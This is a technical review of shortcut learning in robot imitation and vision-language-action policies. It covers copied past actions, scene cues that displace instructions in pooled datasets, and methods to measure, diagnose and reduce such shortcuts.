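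The most reliable way to stop a policy from copying its past actions is to withhold all information about the past, and many recent robot policies receive only the current observation. But some tasks require information about the past. The running robot scored −38 with only the current observation and 820 when it also received the previous one, because a single set of joint positions doesn't show how fast the joints are moving. When Lee withheld both the last command and the velocity from the quadrotor's policy, it began responding to the image and the goal, but its median error on expert frames rose to 0.31 m/s. Spencer and colleagues add that policies often need past actions to move smoothly or to stick to a decision, such as which side of an obstacle to pass.

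Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, tested policies on tasks in which the robot has to remember what it did earlier. A real robot arm had to put exactly two scoops in a bowl, move a block from whichever side it had started on to the other, or replace one mug with another without confusing the old and the new. A two-armed robot had to make the same kind of swap with rolls of tape. Policies without history succeeded in 15% of trials on average. Policies that were simply given the last 16 observations as well did worse, and almost never succeeded on three of the four tasks.

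Torne and colleagues measured how well each action could be predicted from the previous one, as the 2020 study had done using the previous nine. Policies trained by ordinary regression were more predictable than the expert, which is the copycat pattern. Diffusion policies had the opposite problem. They were 10 to 100 times less predictable than the expert because they made too little use of the past actions in the long history they received.

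The remedy, past-token prediction, asks the policy to output its past actions along with the future ones:

$$\hat{a}_{t-k},\,\dots,\,\hat{a}_{t},\,\dots,\,\hat{a}_{t+h} \;=\; \pi(o_{t-k},\,\dots,\,o_t)$$

The policy has to keep track of what it did over the last $k$ steps. Average success on the four real tasks rose to 70%. Success was 80% on the tape task, where both other policies had failed every time. While the robot is working, the policy can also generate several candidate action sequences and carry out the one whose past actions best match what the robot actually did. With five candidates, this raised success by about 5 percentage points on three difficult simulated tasks.

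One remedy hides the previous action and another makes the policy reproduce it because they treat opposite faults. Measuring how predictable a policy's actions are is therefore worthwhile before choosing between them. The type of model isn't a reliable guide to which remedy a policy needs. Lee's policy generates actions by flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, and it copied heavily. One plausible reason is that it received its last command directly as a number, while the policies of Torne and colleagues had to infer past actions from images and joint readings.

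A follow-up makes it less clear why past-token prediction worked. Torne and colleagues first trained the image-processing part of the network on short histories, then froze it while training the rest on long ones. They presented this as a way to save computation. *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026) used past-action prediction in all its basic long-history policies, but they didn't always perform well. When it tested freezing and past-action prediction separately, freezing contributed to success on all but one task, either alone or combined with past-action prediction. Its network design differed from the original, so this isn't an exact replication. But part of the original gain may have come from preventing the image-processing part from learning spurious features of long histories.

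Designers can sometimes give a policy the past information a task needs without including the last command. If the robot must add two scoops, a counter of completed scoops would be enough. If it must remember which side a block came from, a single image from the start of the episode shows this without revealing the arm's last command. Velocity is harder to replace because it is necessary for fast movement and almost identical to the last command. When the policy needs velocity, the training data has to include moments when the right action differs from the current motion, such as starting from rest, stopping for an obstacle or recovering from a push.

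## Scene cues that replace the instruction in pooled robot datasets

Few laboratories can record enough demonstrations to train a general-purpose robot policy, so researchers pool demonstrations from many laboratories. The best-known pool is *Open X-Embodiment* (2023), with over a million episodes from 22 kinds of robot and 21 participating institutions. It combines more than 60 datasets, and some kinds of robot appear far more often than others, as *OXE-AugE* (2025) points out. Single collections can be large too. *Learning Action Priors for Cross-embodiment Robot Manipulation* (2026) lists over 60,000 episodes for BridgeData V2 and 76,000 for DROID, which 50 operators recorded in 564 scenes on three continents.

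Each group chose its own tasks and recorded them in its own rooms with its own cameras. A feature that never changes within a collection, such as the background, can't predict anything there, but it can become a spurious cue when the collections are pooled, because it then identifies the collection and so narrows down the task.

### How the instruction becomes redundant

Suppose two laboratories pool their recordings of the reaching task. Both tables hold a block and a marker in independent random positions. Laboratory A uses a dark table and always gives the instruction "touch the block", while laboratory B uses a white table and always gives the instruction "touch the marker". The colour of the table is a spurious feature, but it predicts the target perfectly. A policy can fit all the demonstrations while ignoring the instruction, and will then touch the block when somebody at the dark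 table asks for the marker.

*Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) derives a limit on how much the instruction can help. For an image $v$, an instruction $\ell$ and an action $a$,

$$0 \le H(a \mid v) - H(a \mid v, \ell) \le H(\ell \mid v)$$

where $H(a \mid v)$ is the uncertainty about the action that remains once the image is known. The difference in the middle is how much a policy can lower its logarithmic loss by reading the instruction. It can't exceed the uncertainty about the instruction given the image, which is zero in the pooled example.

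If each laboratory used the other's instruction in a tenth of its episodes, the limit would rise to 0.47 bits. If the gripper makes its whole movement in one step, as in the regression example, and there are no sensor errors, a policy that doesn't use the instruction has an average squared error of at least $0.1 \times 0.9 \times 2 = 0.18$, a typical miss of 4 cm. Using the instruction removes that error. In a 60-step episode, the incentive to use the instruction is weaker, because after a few steps the image shows which object the gripper is approaching. *APT* (2026) makes a similar point about real datasets, where each instruction accompanies many frames, and when a drawer is visible, the instruction is nearly always to open or close it.

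Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, trained a VLA without instructions. On 24 simulated kitchen tasks, it succeeded in 44.6% of trials, against 47.8% with instructions. On LIBERO, it did badly only on LIBERO-Goal, as did the VLA in *Let It Be Simple*. When trained on two large collections of real recordings, it reached a training loss of 0.13, compared with 0.08 for the full model, and almost never succeeded in simulated test scenes. The gap is more than half the smaller loss, so the instructions did help, although Lian and colleagues call the two losses comparable. Because the model never received instructions, its results show only that the shortcut is available, not that ordinary models take it.

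Ordinary models do take this shortcut, at least after fine-tuning on LIBERO. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 new tasks for LIBERO scenes and tested the published versions of three VLAs on them. π0.5 completed the new task in 13.2% of trials and the scene's original training task instead in 60.9%. OpenVLA-OFT did so in 0.4% and 78.6%, respectively. Some of the new tasks involved unfamiliar objects, so a lack of skill could partly explain the low scores on them, but not why a robot would competently carry out a different task. When the researchers removed the original target object from one set of scenes, average success on the new tasks rose from 20% to 40%.

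### Measuring fragmentation

Xing and colleagues measured how varied the collections in Open X-Embodiment are and how much they overlap. For 27 collections that developers often use for pretraining, they used two pretrained image networks to turn the first image of each episode into a vector of length 1. The similarity of two images with vectors $x$ and $y$ is $e^{-t\lVert x-y\rVert^2}$, where $t$ sets how close two images must be to count as similar. With $t = 20$, the similarity is 0.82 at a distance of 0.1 and 0.007 at a distance of 0.5.

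The diversity of a collection is 1 divided by the average similarity of two images drawn from it. If a collection had $k$ equally common scenes, each always looking the same and very unlike the others, its diversity would be $k$. Diversity is therefore roughly the number of distinguishable scenes. The disparity between collections is the same calculation with the two images drawn from different collections.

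All the robot collections were much less diverse than the image datasets used to train vision models. Even DROID, which was designed to increase variety, was less diverse by several orders of magnitude. The collections also hardly overlapped. Their images were broadly alike, since most show a robot at an indoor table, but images from different collections were almost never close matches. Only 165 of the 182,158 tasks appeared in more than one collection, and only 3.7% of pairs of collections shared a task.

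Some individual datasets are also fragmented. In one from Berkeley, people in the background moved around as the operators switched tasks, so the background came to predict the task. One from Carnegie Mellon consists of separate scenes, each with its own tasks. In Language Table, occasional lighting changes create visible clusters of images but no shortcut, because the changes were independent of the task.

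These measurements mostly cover scenery. Xing and colleagues couldn't measure how much object positions or grasps vary, and they didn't identify which correlations policies exploit in the full dataset.

### The bit of information that diversity leaves behind

To connect fragmentation with shortcuts, Xing and colleagues consider a pool made of two equally large collections. Let $u$ be a factor that matters to the task, such as the instruction, and $v$ one that doesn't, such as the viewpoint. The two are independent within each collection, and the collections have no values of either in common. The uncertainty about $u$ in the pool is

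$$H(u) = \frac{H(u_1) + H(u_2)}{2} + 1$$

where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the factor's values in the first and second collection. The extra bit is the uncertainty about which collection an episode comes from. The same holds for $v$. Since either factor reveals the collection and nothing else about the other factor, their mutual information $I(u,v)$ is exactly 1 bit. Dividing by the average of the two uncertainties gives the normalised mutual information:

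$$\bar{I}(u,v) = \frac{2\,I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)} = \frac{4}{C+4}, \qquad C = H(u_1)+H(u_2)+H(v_1)+H(v_2)$$

If each collection has a single task and a single viewpoint, $C = 0$ and the result is 1, so the viewpoint determines the task. If each collection has four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints, each term is 2 bits, $C = 8$, and the result is $4/12$, or about 0.33.

However, the mutual information is still 1 bit. Adding variety within the collections increases the denominator, but the viewpoint identifies the collection as reliably as before. The viewpoint now leaves 2 bits of uncertainty about the task, so the policy has to use the instruction to choose among four possibilities. A policy that interprets the whole instruction no longer needs the viewpoint. But a policy could achieve the same loss by using the viewpoint to identify the collection and the instruction only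 to choose a task within it.

The mutual information falls below 1 bit only when the collections overlap. Xing and colleagues derive an upper limit on the normalised value that reaches zero when the collections share all their tasks and viewpoints, but the proof holds only if each shared value is equally common in both collections. Suppose laboratory A uses the dark table in 90% of its episodes and, independently, asks for the block in 90%, while laboratory B does each in 10%. Both laboratories use both tables and both instructions, so the limit is zero. Yet the mutual information is 0.32 bits, and a policy that guesses the instruction from the table is right 82% of the time. Collections therefore need to share tasks and scenes in similar proportions, and adding a few overlapping episodes won't achieve that.

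Xing and colleagues also explain why a policy might rely on the scene even when the instruction predicts the action just as well. A linear model learns a feature sooner when two collections differ more in it, just as it learned the marker's position sooner when that was recorded in centimetres. In Open X-Embodiment, the collections differ more in their images than in their instructions.

### Testing the theory with two viewpoints

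To test these ideas, Xing and colleagues used simulated tasks in which an arm puts a bowl on a plate. The bowl's starting position and the matching instruction defined the task. They built two sets of demonstrations, each with its own tasks and range of camera viewpoints, and trained on both. They then ran a crossed test, pairing the tasks of one set with the viewpoints of the other, a combination absent from training. People watched every trial and scored it 1 if the robot clearly did the wrong task, 0.5 if its behaviour was mixed, and 0 if it tried to follow the instruction.

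Xing and colleagues tested Diffusion Policy, which received no instructions, and two VLAs, the small MiniVLA and a pretrained π0. Widening the range of viewpoints within each set reduced shortcuts in all three models, as did bringing the two ranges closer together. All three went from never succeeding in the crossed test to sometimes succeeding. The shortcut usually disappeared first, and success came only with further diversity. Greater variation in the bowl's position helped the two VLAs but not Diffusion Policy, perhaps because it had no instruction to use instead. The viewpoints were chosen to find where each model's behaviour changed, so the results show the direction of the effect better than its typical size.

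Increasing the number of viewpoints from two to ten, with a different one for each task, reduced MiniVLA's success in the crossed test to zero. Identifying one of ten tasks takes 3.3 bits, and the viewpoint provides 1 of them when the tasks are split equally between two viewpoints, but all of them when each task has its own.

They also tested π0 on a real arm. The arm put a tissue bag on a plate in 20 demonstrations filmed from the left, and a snack bag on the plate in another 20 filmed from the right. Both bags were on the table every time. After fine-tuning π0 on these demonstrations, they swapped the viewpoints and ran 10 trials from each.

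| Training data | Shortcut score | Success with swapped viewpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Original two tasks | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Plus a third object, filmed from both viewpoints | 0 | 0.75 |
| Plus generated images from the other viewpoint | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The third object linked the two sets because it appeared under both viewpoints. If the four combinations of object and viewpoint were equally common, adding it cut the mutual information from 1 bit to 0.5. The shortcut disappeared even though the viewpoint still separated the tissue bag from the snack bag perfectly. Presumably the model now had to use the instruction to choose between two objects under each viewpoint, and applied what it had learned to the untrained pairs. This suggests that not every task in a large pool has to be recorded in every scene. However, the experiment had no comparison with an equal number of extra demonstrations of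 the original pairs, so some of the gain in success could come from having more data.

Yang, Finn and Sadigh (2026), in *Data Analogies Enable Efficient Cross-Embodiment Transfer*, found a related benefit from pairing demonstrations from different robots. They recorded two robots doing the same task with the same objects in the same places, and matched the two movements step by step. Fine-tuning π0.5 with these pairs raised success on a new real robot by an average of 22.5 percentage points compared with large unpaired datasets. Broad variety in the data mattered most when the camera changed, while pairing mattered most when the gripper or arm changed. Because they measured transfer rather than shortcuts, the result supports the use of paired data more than the explanation that it works by reducing shortcuts.

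### Identical data, different backbones

Xing and colleagues treat shortcuts as a consequence of the data. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) kept the data fixed and changed the model. They trained several VLAs on the same two bowl tasks, with a different viewpoint for each task, then tested them with one task's instruction and the other's viewpoint. When the viewpoints were far apart, π0, π0.5 and MiniVLA did the wrong task in 99% to 100% of these trials, while SmolVLA, a much smaller model, never did.

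SmolVLA differs from π0 in many ways, so the researchers also built versions of SmolVLA that differed only in the backbone, the pretrained vision-language model. With an earlier version of SmolVLA's own backbone, the policy took the shortcut in 45% of crossed trials. PaliGemma, the backbone of π0, made the policy more prone to shortcuts than any other backbone they tried. Qwen2.5-VL had the best scores on general vision-language benchmarks, but the policy built on it also often took the shortcut.

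Earlier training on robot data mattered too. In a second simulator, the background colour indicated where to put a cube. The standard SmolVLA never took this shortcut, but it did in every crossed trial when the component that generates actions started from random weights. *APT* also finds that a randomly initialised action component tends to take the visual shortcut. But pretraining on robot data isn't sufficient protection, since π0 and π0.5 had plenty of it and still took shortcuts.

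To see where the shortcut enters, Gerigk and colleagues blocked the action component's attention to one input at a time, layer by layer. In every model they examined, the image pushed the internal representation of the action towards the wrong task in the early layers. In SmolVLA, the instruction pushed it back in later layers, but in π0 this correction was weak or absent.

In the bowl experiment, SmolVLA never did the wrong task, but it completed the instructed one in only 10% of crossed trials. On a real robot, it did take the shortcut, in 27.5% of crossed trials, when cup colour and background both indicated the target.

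### Making the image a less reliable guide

Gerigk and colleagues propose a training method called task scrubbing. It resembles the adversarial remedy for copied actions, but here the adversary tries to guess the task instead of the previous action. A small classifier receives the average of the image features and predicts which task the episode belongs to. The total loss is

$$L = L_{\text{action}} + w\,L_{\text{task}}$$

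where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the classifier's error and $w$ sets its influence. Training adjusts the classifier to reduce this error, but reverses the gradient before it reaches the image-processing part of the network, which therefore learns to make the classifier fail. If that part is frozen, the researchers add a small trainable layer after it.

The table gives success and shortcut rates for the bowl tasks, before and after task scrubbing, averaged over three training runs.

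| Model | Wrong task in crossed trials | Success in crossed trials | Success in familiar trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0% → 0% | 10% → 73% | 62% → 74% |
| SmolVLA, older backbone | 45% → 0% | 4% → 64% | 37% → 66% |
| MiniVLA | 100% → 0% | 0% → 26% | 50% → 44% |
| π0 | 99% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 70% → 69% |
| π0.5 | 100% → 28% | 0% → 28% | 66% → 45% |

A new classifier trained afterwards could still identify the task from the image features, so the method doesn't erase that information. Gerigk and colleagues think that the features keep changing while the network is trained to defeat the classifier, which makes the instruction a more stable signal for the action component. Simply penalising attention to the image worked for the SmolVLA models, but π0 still used shortcuts in 68% of crossed trials.

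On a real two-armed robot, SmolVLA with the older backbone went from 0% to 100% success in crossed trials where both cup colour and background were misleading. Each real-robot result comes from a single training run.

Even with this method, one of the three π0.5 runs followed the shortcut in about 90% of crossed trials. In the cube simulator, π0.5's success in familiar trials fell from 97% to 57%. The method requires task labels, and the researchers chose $w$ partly by success in crossed trials, which an engineer can't measure without knowing the shortcut. They tested the method only on pairs of tasks. With hundreds of tasks, many legitimate differences between scenes would also help the classifier, and it isn't clear what would happen if the network were trained to hide them all.

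### Why twice the data barely helped

Pooling adds demonstrations faster than it adds new combinations of features. Liu and colleagues used a single collection to test whether more data alone would help. A robot had to put a named object in a named container, with six objects and three containers drawn from 100 items. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 500 demonstrations, then compared the result with those from adding more data of the same kind and from making three targeted changes.

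The first change inserts a distracting object into the wrist camera's images, away from the gripper's path, so the recorded action remains correct. The second adds detailed captions, such as replacing "pick up the mug" with a description of the mug's colour, its position and the hand that grasps it. The third adds random motion and failed attempts, labelled with what the robot actually did. A failed grasp might become a correct example of moving the empty gripper left and opening it.

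| Training | Success | Reaches for a distractor | Lifts after an empty grasp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 42% | 68% | 82% |
| Twice the demonstrations | 48% | 66% | 80% |
| Image noise and dropout | 44% | 60% | 82% |
| No wrist camera | 26% | 12% | 88% |
| Inserted distractors only | 52% | 36% | 80% |
| Detailed captions only | 54% | 62% | 78% |
| Relabelled segments only | 56% | 64% | 44% |
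| All three changes | 84% | 20% | 24% |

Each figure comes from 50 trials, so differences of a few points mean little, but the gap between 48% and 84% is large. All runs used the same number of training steps. As the number of demonstrations increased from 125 to 1,000, the success rate of ordinary fine-tuning rose from 30% to 48%, while reaches for a distractor fell only from 74% to 66%. With the three changes, success rose from 48% to 96% over the same range, and reaches for a distractor fell from 38% to 14%.

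The shortcuts persisted because the demonstrations fit them. An operator who reaches for an object brings it to the centre of the wrist camera's view, so "go to the object that fills the view" and "go to the object named in the instruction" predict the same action in every recording. More recordings of this kind also fit both rules. They do give the policy more examples of grasping, which can raise success without changing the rule it follows, but they never show what to do after an empty grasp.

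The wrist camera's images contained both the shortcut and information that the policy needed. Removing the camera stopped most reaches for the wrong object, but the robot then struggled to reach for the right one. In a separate test, it selected the instructed object in 48% of trials without the camera and 88% with it.

The comparisons also show that the choice of edit matters. When Liu and colleagues inserted distractors anywhere in the wrist image, including in the gripper's path, success fell to 40%, because the recorded action would have hit some of them. Paraphrasing the instructions gave 44%, and replacing the failed and random segments with an equal amount of successful demonstrations gave 46%. The relabelled segments are extra recordings that somebody has to collect and check, and on their own they can't teach the robot to retry after a missed grasp.

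### Editing the images

When nobody can return to the original laboratories, software can create some of the missing combinations. In the two-bag experiment, Xing and colleagues recreated each demonstration from the other camera's viewpoint, using a model that generates a new view of a scene from a single image. This weakened the shortcut, but less than recording a third object did.

They also swapped objects between scenes. A segmentation model cuts the target object out of an image, and a second model fills the gap. The software then pastes another object in the target's place and puts the original elsewhere as a distractor. In a test with a banana and a watermelon, each recorded from its own viewpoint and background, this lowered the shortcut score on a real arm from 0.8 to 0.25. In simulation, the score fell only from 1.0 to 0.68. They haven't tried either method on a dataset as large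 as Open X-Embodiment.

Edited images can be wrong in ways that matter. If the software leaves a smeared edge around every pasted watermelon, the smear predicts the action and becomes a new spurious feature. Tong and colleagues name such artefacts as a limitation of their own method, which generates videos with new backgrounds and lighting. They also measured what happens as the share of generated videos grows, using π0 and a cloth-folding task:

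| Generated videos per real one | Error in new scenes | Error in familiar scenes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0700 | 0.0021 |
| 1 | 0.0010 | 0.0036 |
| 2 | 0.0010 | 0.0034 |
| 3 | 0.0242 | 0.0037 |
| 4 | 0.0015 | 0.0037 |
| 5 | 0.0018 | 0.0048 |

Any amount of generated video made the policy less accurate in familiar scenes. Tong and colleagues attribute the jump in error at a ratio of 3 to a breakdown in the learning signal. But the error is low again at 4 and 5, so an unstable training run seems at least as likely. On a real robot, data mixed by their method raised π0's success at picking up a toy against a new background from 5% to 85%, with 20 trials for each figure.

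### Changing what the policy represents

A policy can also learn from edited images which differences to ignore. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called DILL, which first trains two video networks on altered copies of robot recordings. One learns to give the same output for a clip whatever its viewpoint or background, and the other learns to recognise the alteration regardless of the clip. The policy then learns to predict the first network's output for the next few moments and bases its actions partly on that prediction.

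In a crossed test with two viewpoints, DILL raised success from 0 to 0.58 and cut the shortcut score from 0.73 to 0.05. A variant that used the same altered recordings but predicted the output of an ordinary video network stayed at 0 success. On a real robot, DILL raised success in crossed trials from 30% to 80%. A version that represented the present instead of the future did equally well in those trials, so the protection against shortcuts seems to come from ignoring the scenery rather than from predicting the future. The method covers only the kinds of visual change that someone has simulated, and Kim and colleagues warn that a background irrelevant to one task may matter in another.

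Other methods strengthen the instruction directly. Fang and colleagues compute one action with the instruction and one without, then exaggerate the difference:

$$a = a_{\text{image}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{image+text}} - a_{\text{image}})$$

This raised π0.5's success on their new tasks from 13.2% to 21.7% with a separate image-only model and a suitable $\omega$. Lian and colleagues instead change the training loss to favour internal action features that reveal more about the instruction than the image alone does. Average success on four simulated tasks rose from 55% to 67%, but these tasks weren't a crossed test.

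### Is the cause the data or the model?

Whether a policy takes a shortcut does not depend on the data alone. In experiments by Gerigk and colleagues, one model took the shortcut every time, while another trained on the same demonstrations never did. When the instruction and the scene predict the demonstrated actions equally well, the backbone and the earlier training can determine which one the policy uses.

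When different tasks share a scene in the training data, a policy that ignores the instruction makes errors that training can correct, whatever its architecture. Xing and colleagues found that changing the data reduced shortcuts in all three kinds of model they tested. Choosing a better backbone is less dependable, because neither its size nor its benchmark scores predict whether it will avoid a shortcut, and a model that avoids one cue may rely on another.

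Xing and colleagues also cite the practice of leading developers to support their view. π0.5 and Google's Gemini Robotics rely mainly on controlled datasets of the kind they recommend, and make little use of Open X-Embodiment. These models also differ from earlier ones in many other ways, so their performance is weak evidence about the effect of the training data. Careful pretraining also doesn't stop a model from learning shortcuts during fine-tuning, as π0.5's failures after fine-tuning on two viewpoints show. A team that adapts a pretrained model with a few dozen demonstrations can therefore teach it to follow scene cues instead of the instruction, and should record at least two different tasks in every scene.

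## Testing a trained policy for shortcuts and tracing them to the data

Engineers usually judge a trained policy by its held-out loss and its success rate, and both can favour a policy with a shortcut. Suppose a grasp in the reaching task succeeds if the gripper stops within 3 cm of the block, and all errors are normally distributed. While the marker stays beside the block, the policy that uses both the marker and the measured block position has a lower held-out loss than the policy that uses only the measured block position, and it succeeds in 99.9% of episodes, against 87%. When somebody places the marker independently of the block, the success rate of the policy that uses both inputs falls to 21%. This drop alone doesn't identify the cause, since a camera knocked out of place could do as much damage.

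Finding the cause takes five steps, and it makes sense to start with the ones that don't need the robot.

### 1. List the suspects from the collection log

The engineer makes a table with one row per episode. The columns record everything that could have differed between episodes, such as the marker's position, the lighting, the operator, the time of day and the camera's position. The last column records what the expert did, such as where the gripper stopped.

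The next step is to correlate each column with the expert's action. With 200 episodes and 20 unrelated features, the strongest chance correlation exceeds 0.21 in only about one dataset in twenty, so any feature above that is worth testing. The marker's correlation is 0.995. Plotting each feature is also worthwhile, because a correlation coefficient misses some patterns. For example, if the operator brightens the lamp whenever the block is far from the centre on either side, the lamp's brightness has zero correlation with the gripper's final position but still predicts how far to reach.

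The measured block's correlation with the action is 0.981, slightly lower than the marker's, so this step can't separate causes from correlates. To tell them apart, the engineer has to question or test the expert. If the operators named the relevant objects while demonstrating, as in the study by Dai and colleagues, the data already contains part of the answer.

Some possible shortcuts won't stand out in this table, such as a marker that never moved. The previous command, the velocity and the elapsed time change within an episode, and they belong on the list whenever the policy receives them.

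### 2. Edit one input at a time

As in the action-drift test, the engineer runs the policy on a recorded observation and on a copy with one change, then compares the two outputs. Moving only the marker by 10 cm shifts the first policy's command by 7.9 cm. Moving only the measured block by 10 cm shifts the command by 2 cm, although the operator would have followed the block the full 10 cm. The engineer needs both edits because a policy that always outputs the same command would pass the marker test.

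Liu and colleagues combine the two results in a measure called GroundFscore. Let $\delta$ be the change in the policy's output after an edit. For edits that should not matter, $R$ is the average size of $\delta$ relative to the expert's original action $a^*$. For edits that should matter, $S$ is the average share of the required change $\Delta a^*$ that the policy makes:

$$R = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\lVert a^*\rVert}\right], \qquad S = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\langle \delta,\, \Delta a^*\rangle}{\lVert\Delta a^*\rVert^2}\right], \qquad \text{score} = \frac{2S(1-R)}{S+1-R}$$

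The inner product in $S$ counts only movement in the required direction. Both $R$ and $S$ are limited to the range from 0 to 1. With $R = 0.3$ and $S = 0.6$, the score is $0.84/1.3 \approx 0.65$. A policy that ignores the input has $R = 0$ and $S = 0$, so it scores 0.

Here are the scores for the linear policies in the reaching task, when the original movement and both edits are 10 cm:

| Policy | R | S | Score |
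|---|---|---|---|
| Marker always beside the block in training | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Marker placed at random in a tenth of episodes | 0.15 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Measured block only | 0 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Never moves | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Moving the marker 5 cm instead of 10 would halve $R$, so scores are comparable only when the edits are the same.

Liu and colleagues used 100 held-out observations from their pick-and-place task. Their harmless edits included adding an object away from the gripper's path and paraphrasing the instruction. Their meaningful edits included moving the target, naming another object and showing a gripper that had closed on nothing. To find the required change, they recorded an expert acting from the same state under the original and edited conditions. The score therefore requires extra expert recordings but no policy rollouts.

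Increasing the number of demonstrations in ordinary fine-tuning from 125 to 1,000 raised the success rate by 18 percentage points, but the average score only from 0.21 to 0.25. Removing the wrist camera, which had reduced reaches for a distractor, lowered the visual score from 0.28 to 0.16.

The validation compared 36 policies, from 12 training conditions with three random seeds each, in robot trials designed to provoke shortcuts. The score's rank correlation with avoiding failure was 0.72 (95% interval 0.49 to 0.86), compared with 0.31 for ordinary task success (−0.06 to 0.60). The two halves of the score had lower correlations on their own, 0.44 for $1-R$ and 0.38 for $S$. This is good evidence for the score in that setting, but the correlation may be weaker for other models and shortcuts, because all 36 policies were versions of π0.5 and several had trained on changes much like the score's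 edits.

Gerigk and colleagues look inside the model instead. Their "action margin" applies when two training tasks each came with their own scene. They give the model the image from one task and the instruction from the other, and read out $h$, the internal representation from which it computes the action. They compare $h$ with two averages from the training combinations, $c_{\text{task}}$ for the one with the same instruction and $c_{\text{cue}}$ for the one with the same scene:

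$$m = \frac{\lVert h - c_{\text{task}}\rVert - \lVert h - c_{\text{cue}}\rVert}{\lVert c_{\text{task}} - c_{\text{cue}}\rVert}$$

The margin runs from −1, when the representation matches the instructed task, to 1, when it matches the scene. For the linear reaching policy, we can use the output as $h$. With the block 10 cm to the right and the marker 10 cm to the left, the policy moves 6 cm left. In training, when both were on the same side, it moved 9.9 cm toward them. The margin is therefore $(15.9 - 4.0)/19.8 \approx 0.6$. The policy without the marker has a margin of −1.

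Across 21 combinations of seven models and three viewpoint differences, the margin correlated with the shortcut rate, the share of crossed trials in which the robot attempted the wrong task. Kendall's τ was 0.83, so roughly 11 of every 12 pairs of combinations had the same order on both measures. This figure isn't comparable with the 0.72 for GroundFscore, which is a different statistic from a different experiment. The margin is easy to measure for instructions, because software can swap the text without changing the image. However, it requires access to the model's internals, and Gerigk and colleagues tested it only with pairs of tasks.

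Offline edits mostly use frames from the expert's rollouts, and a policy may respond differently in the states it reaches itself, as Lee's quadrotor did. Editing can also leave smears in the image, and these, rather than the suspected cue, may change the policy's output. A positive result therefore needs a test on the robot.

### 3. Cross the features on the robot

In the reaching task, the engineer puts the block 10 cm to the right and the marker 10 cm to the left, then reverses them in half of the trials. Some ordinary trials, with the marker beside the block, go in between to check that the policy can grasp at all. The scoring rule should be fixed in advance, for example by where the gripper first closes:

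- within 3 cm of the block, a success
- nearer to the marker than to the block, a shortcut
- anywhere else, another failure

The policy trained without random markers closes the gripper about 4 cm from the marker and 16 cm from the block, so it is clearly using the marker as a shortcut. The policy trained with random markers in a tenth of episodes stops about 3 cm short of the block. This miss will often count as a different kind of failure, even though the marker is part of the reason for it, so the closing position is worth recording along with the failure category.

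Gerigk and colleagues use a similar rule, counting a shortcut when the gripper is nearer to the wrong bowl as it first closes. This rule distinguishes π0, which almost always took the shortcut, from SmolVLA, which usually failed without taking it, even though their success rates were similar.

Liu and colleagues also scored three outcomes when they tested whether a familiar object triggers a familiar action. They chose five pairs of simulated tasks that share an object, such as pressing a stapler and moving it, then set up the scene for one task and gave the instruction for the other. In 100 trials, π0.5 with ordinary fine-tuning followed the instruction in 36, performed the scene's usual task in 52 and failed some other way in 12. With their modified training data, the figures were 71, 19 and 10. Other failures hardly changed, so nearly all the improvement came from fewer shortcuts.

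Removing an object, like moving it, can reveal a shortcut. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) removed the salad dressing from a simulated scene and told the robot to pick it up. The arm still reached for the bottle's usual place and closed its gripper on nothing. When they put the bottle back and gave random letters as the instruction, the robot picked it up as usual. These are individual examples rather than rates, but poor aim would not explain either of them.

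### How many trials are enough

Suppose the policy goes to the marker in 12 of 20 crossed trials. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the true rate, based on the observed share $\hat p$, the number of trials $n$ and, for 95% confidence, $z = 1.96$:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}} = \frac{0.696 \pm 0.235}{1.192}$$

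The interval is about 39% to 78%. Twenty trials are enough to show that the shortcut exists, but not whether it controls a minority or a large majority of episodes. Narrowing the interval to about 10 percentage points either side would take roughly 90 trials. If no shortcut appears in 20 trials, the true rate could still be as high as 16%.

The calculation assumes independent trials. Testing four layouts five times each provides less information about new layouts than testing 20 different layouts once each. Testing one trained policy also provides little evidence about the training method when results vary between random seeds, as they did for π0.5 in the experiments by Gerigk and colleagues.

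Comparing two policies takes fewer trials if both are tested on the same layouts. Suppose the old policy follows the marker in 12 of 20 layouts and a repaired one does so in 6 of 20. If each policy had its own random layouts, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 11% of the time. If both had the same layouts, and the old policy also followed the marker in all 6 layouts where the repaired one did, they would differ in six layouts, always in favour of the repair. A result this one-sided would arise by chance about 3% of the time. Liu and colleagues stored 50 layouts and restored each one for every policy.

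Paired results also show where two policies differ. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) tested policies on the same 1,506 simulated tasks. Among the tasks where the camera had been moved, one version of its new method succeeded in 71 where its baseline failed, and failed in 9 where the baseline succeeded. For another version, built on a different pretrained model and compared with its own baseline, these counts were nearly equal, at 31 and 28.

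### What perturbation suites can and can't show

Those 1,506 tasks came from a perturbation suite, a ready-made collection of altered test scenes. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, built it by changing seven things in the LIBERO tasks: object layout, camera, the robot's starting pose, wording, lighting, background and image noise. The suite has 10,030 tasks. In their initial tests of ten models, small changes often caused large drops:

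| Success | Original | Camera moved | Robot starts elsewhere | Instruction reworded | Background changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 94% | 16% | 7% | 61% | 79% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97% | 60% | 37% | 82% | 92% |

A suite like this quickly finds conditions in which a policy is unreliable, but a drop in performance doesn't prove that the policy uses a shortcut. Moving the camera changes where the target appears in the image, so even a policy that relies only on the target could fail because it never learned to convert the new view into a movement. Blur can hide the target altogether. A shortcut is a better explanation when the robot competently does what the spurious feature indicates.

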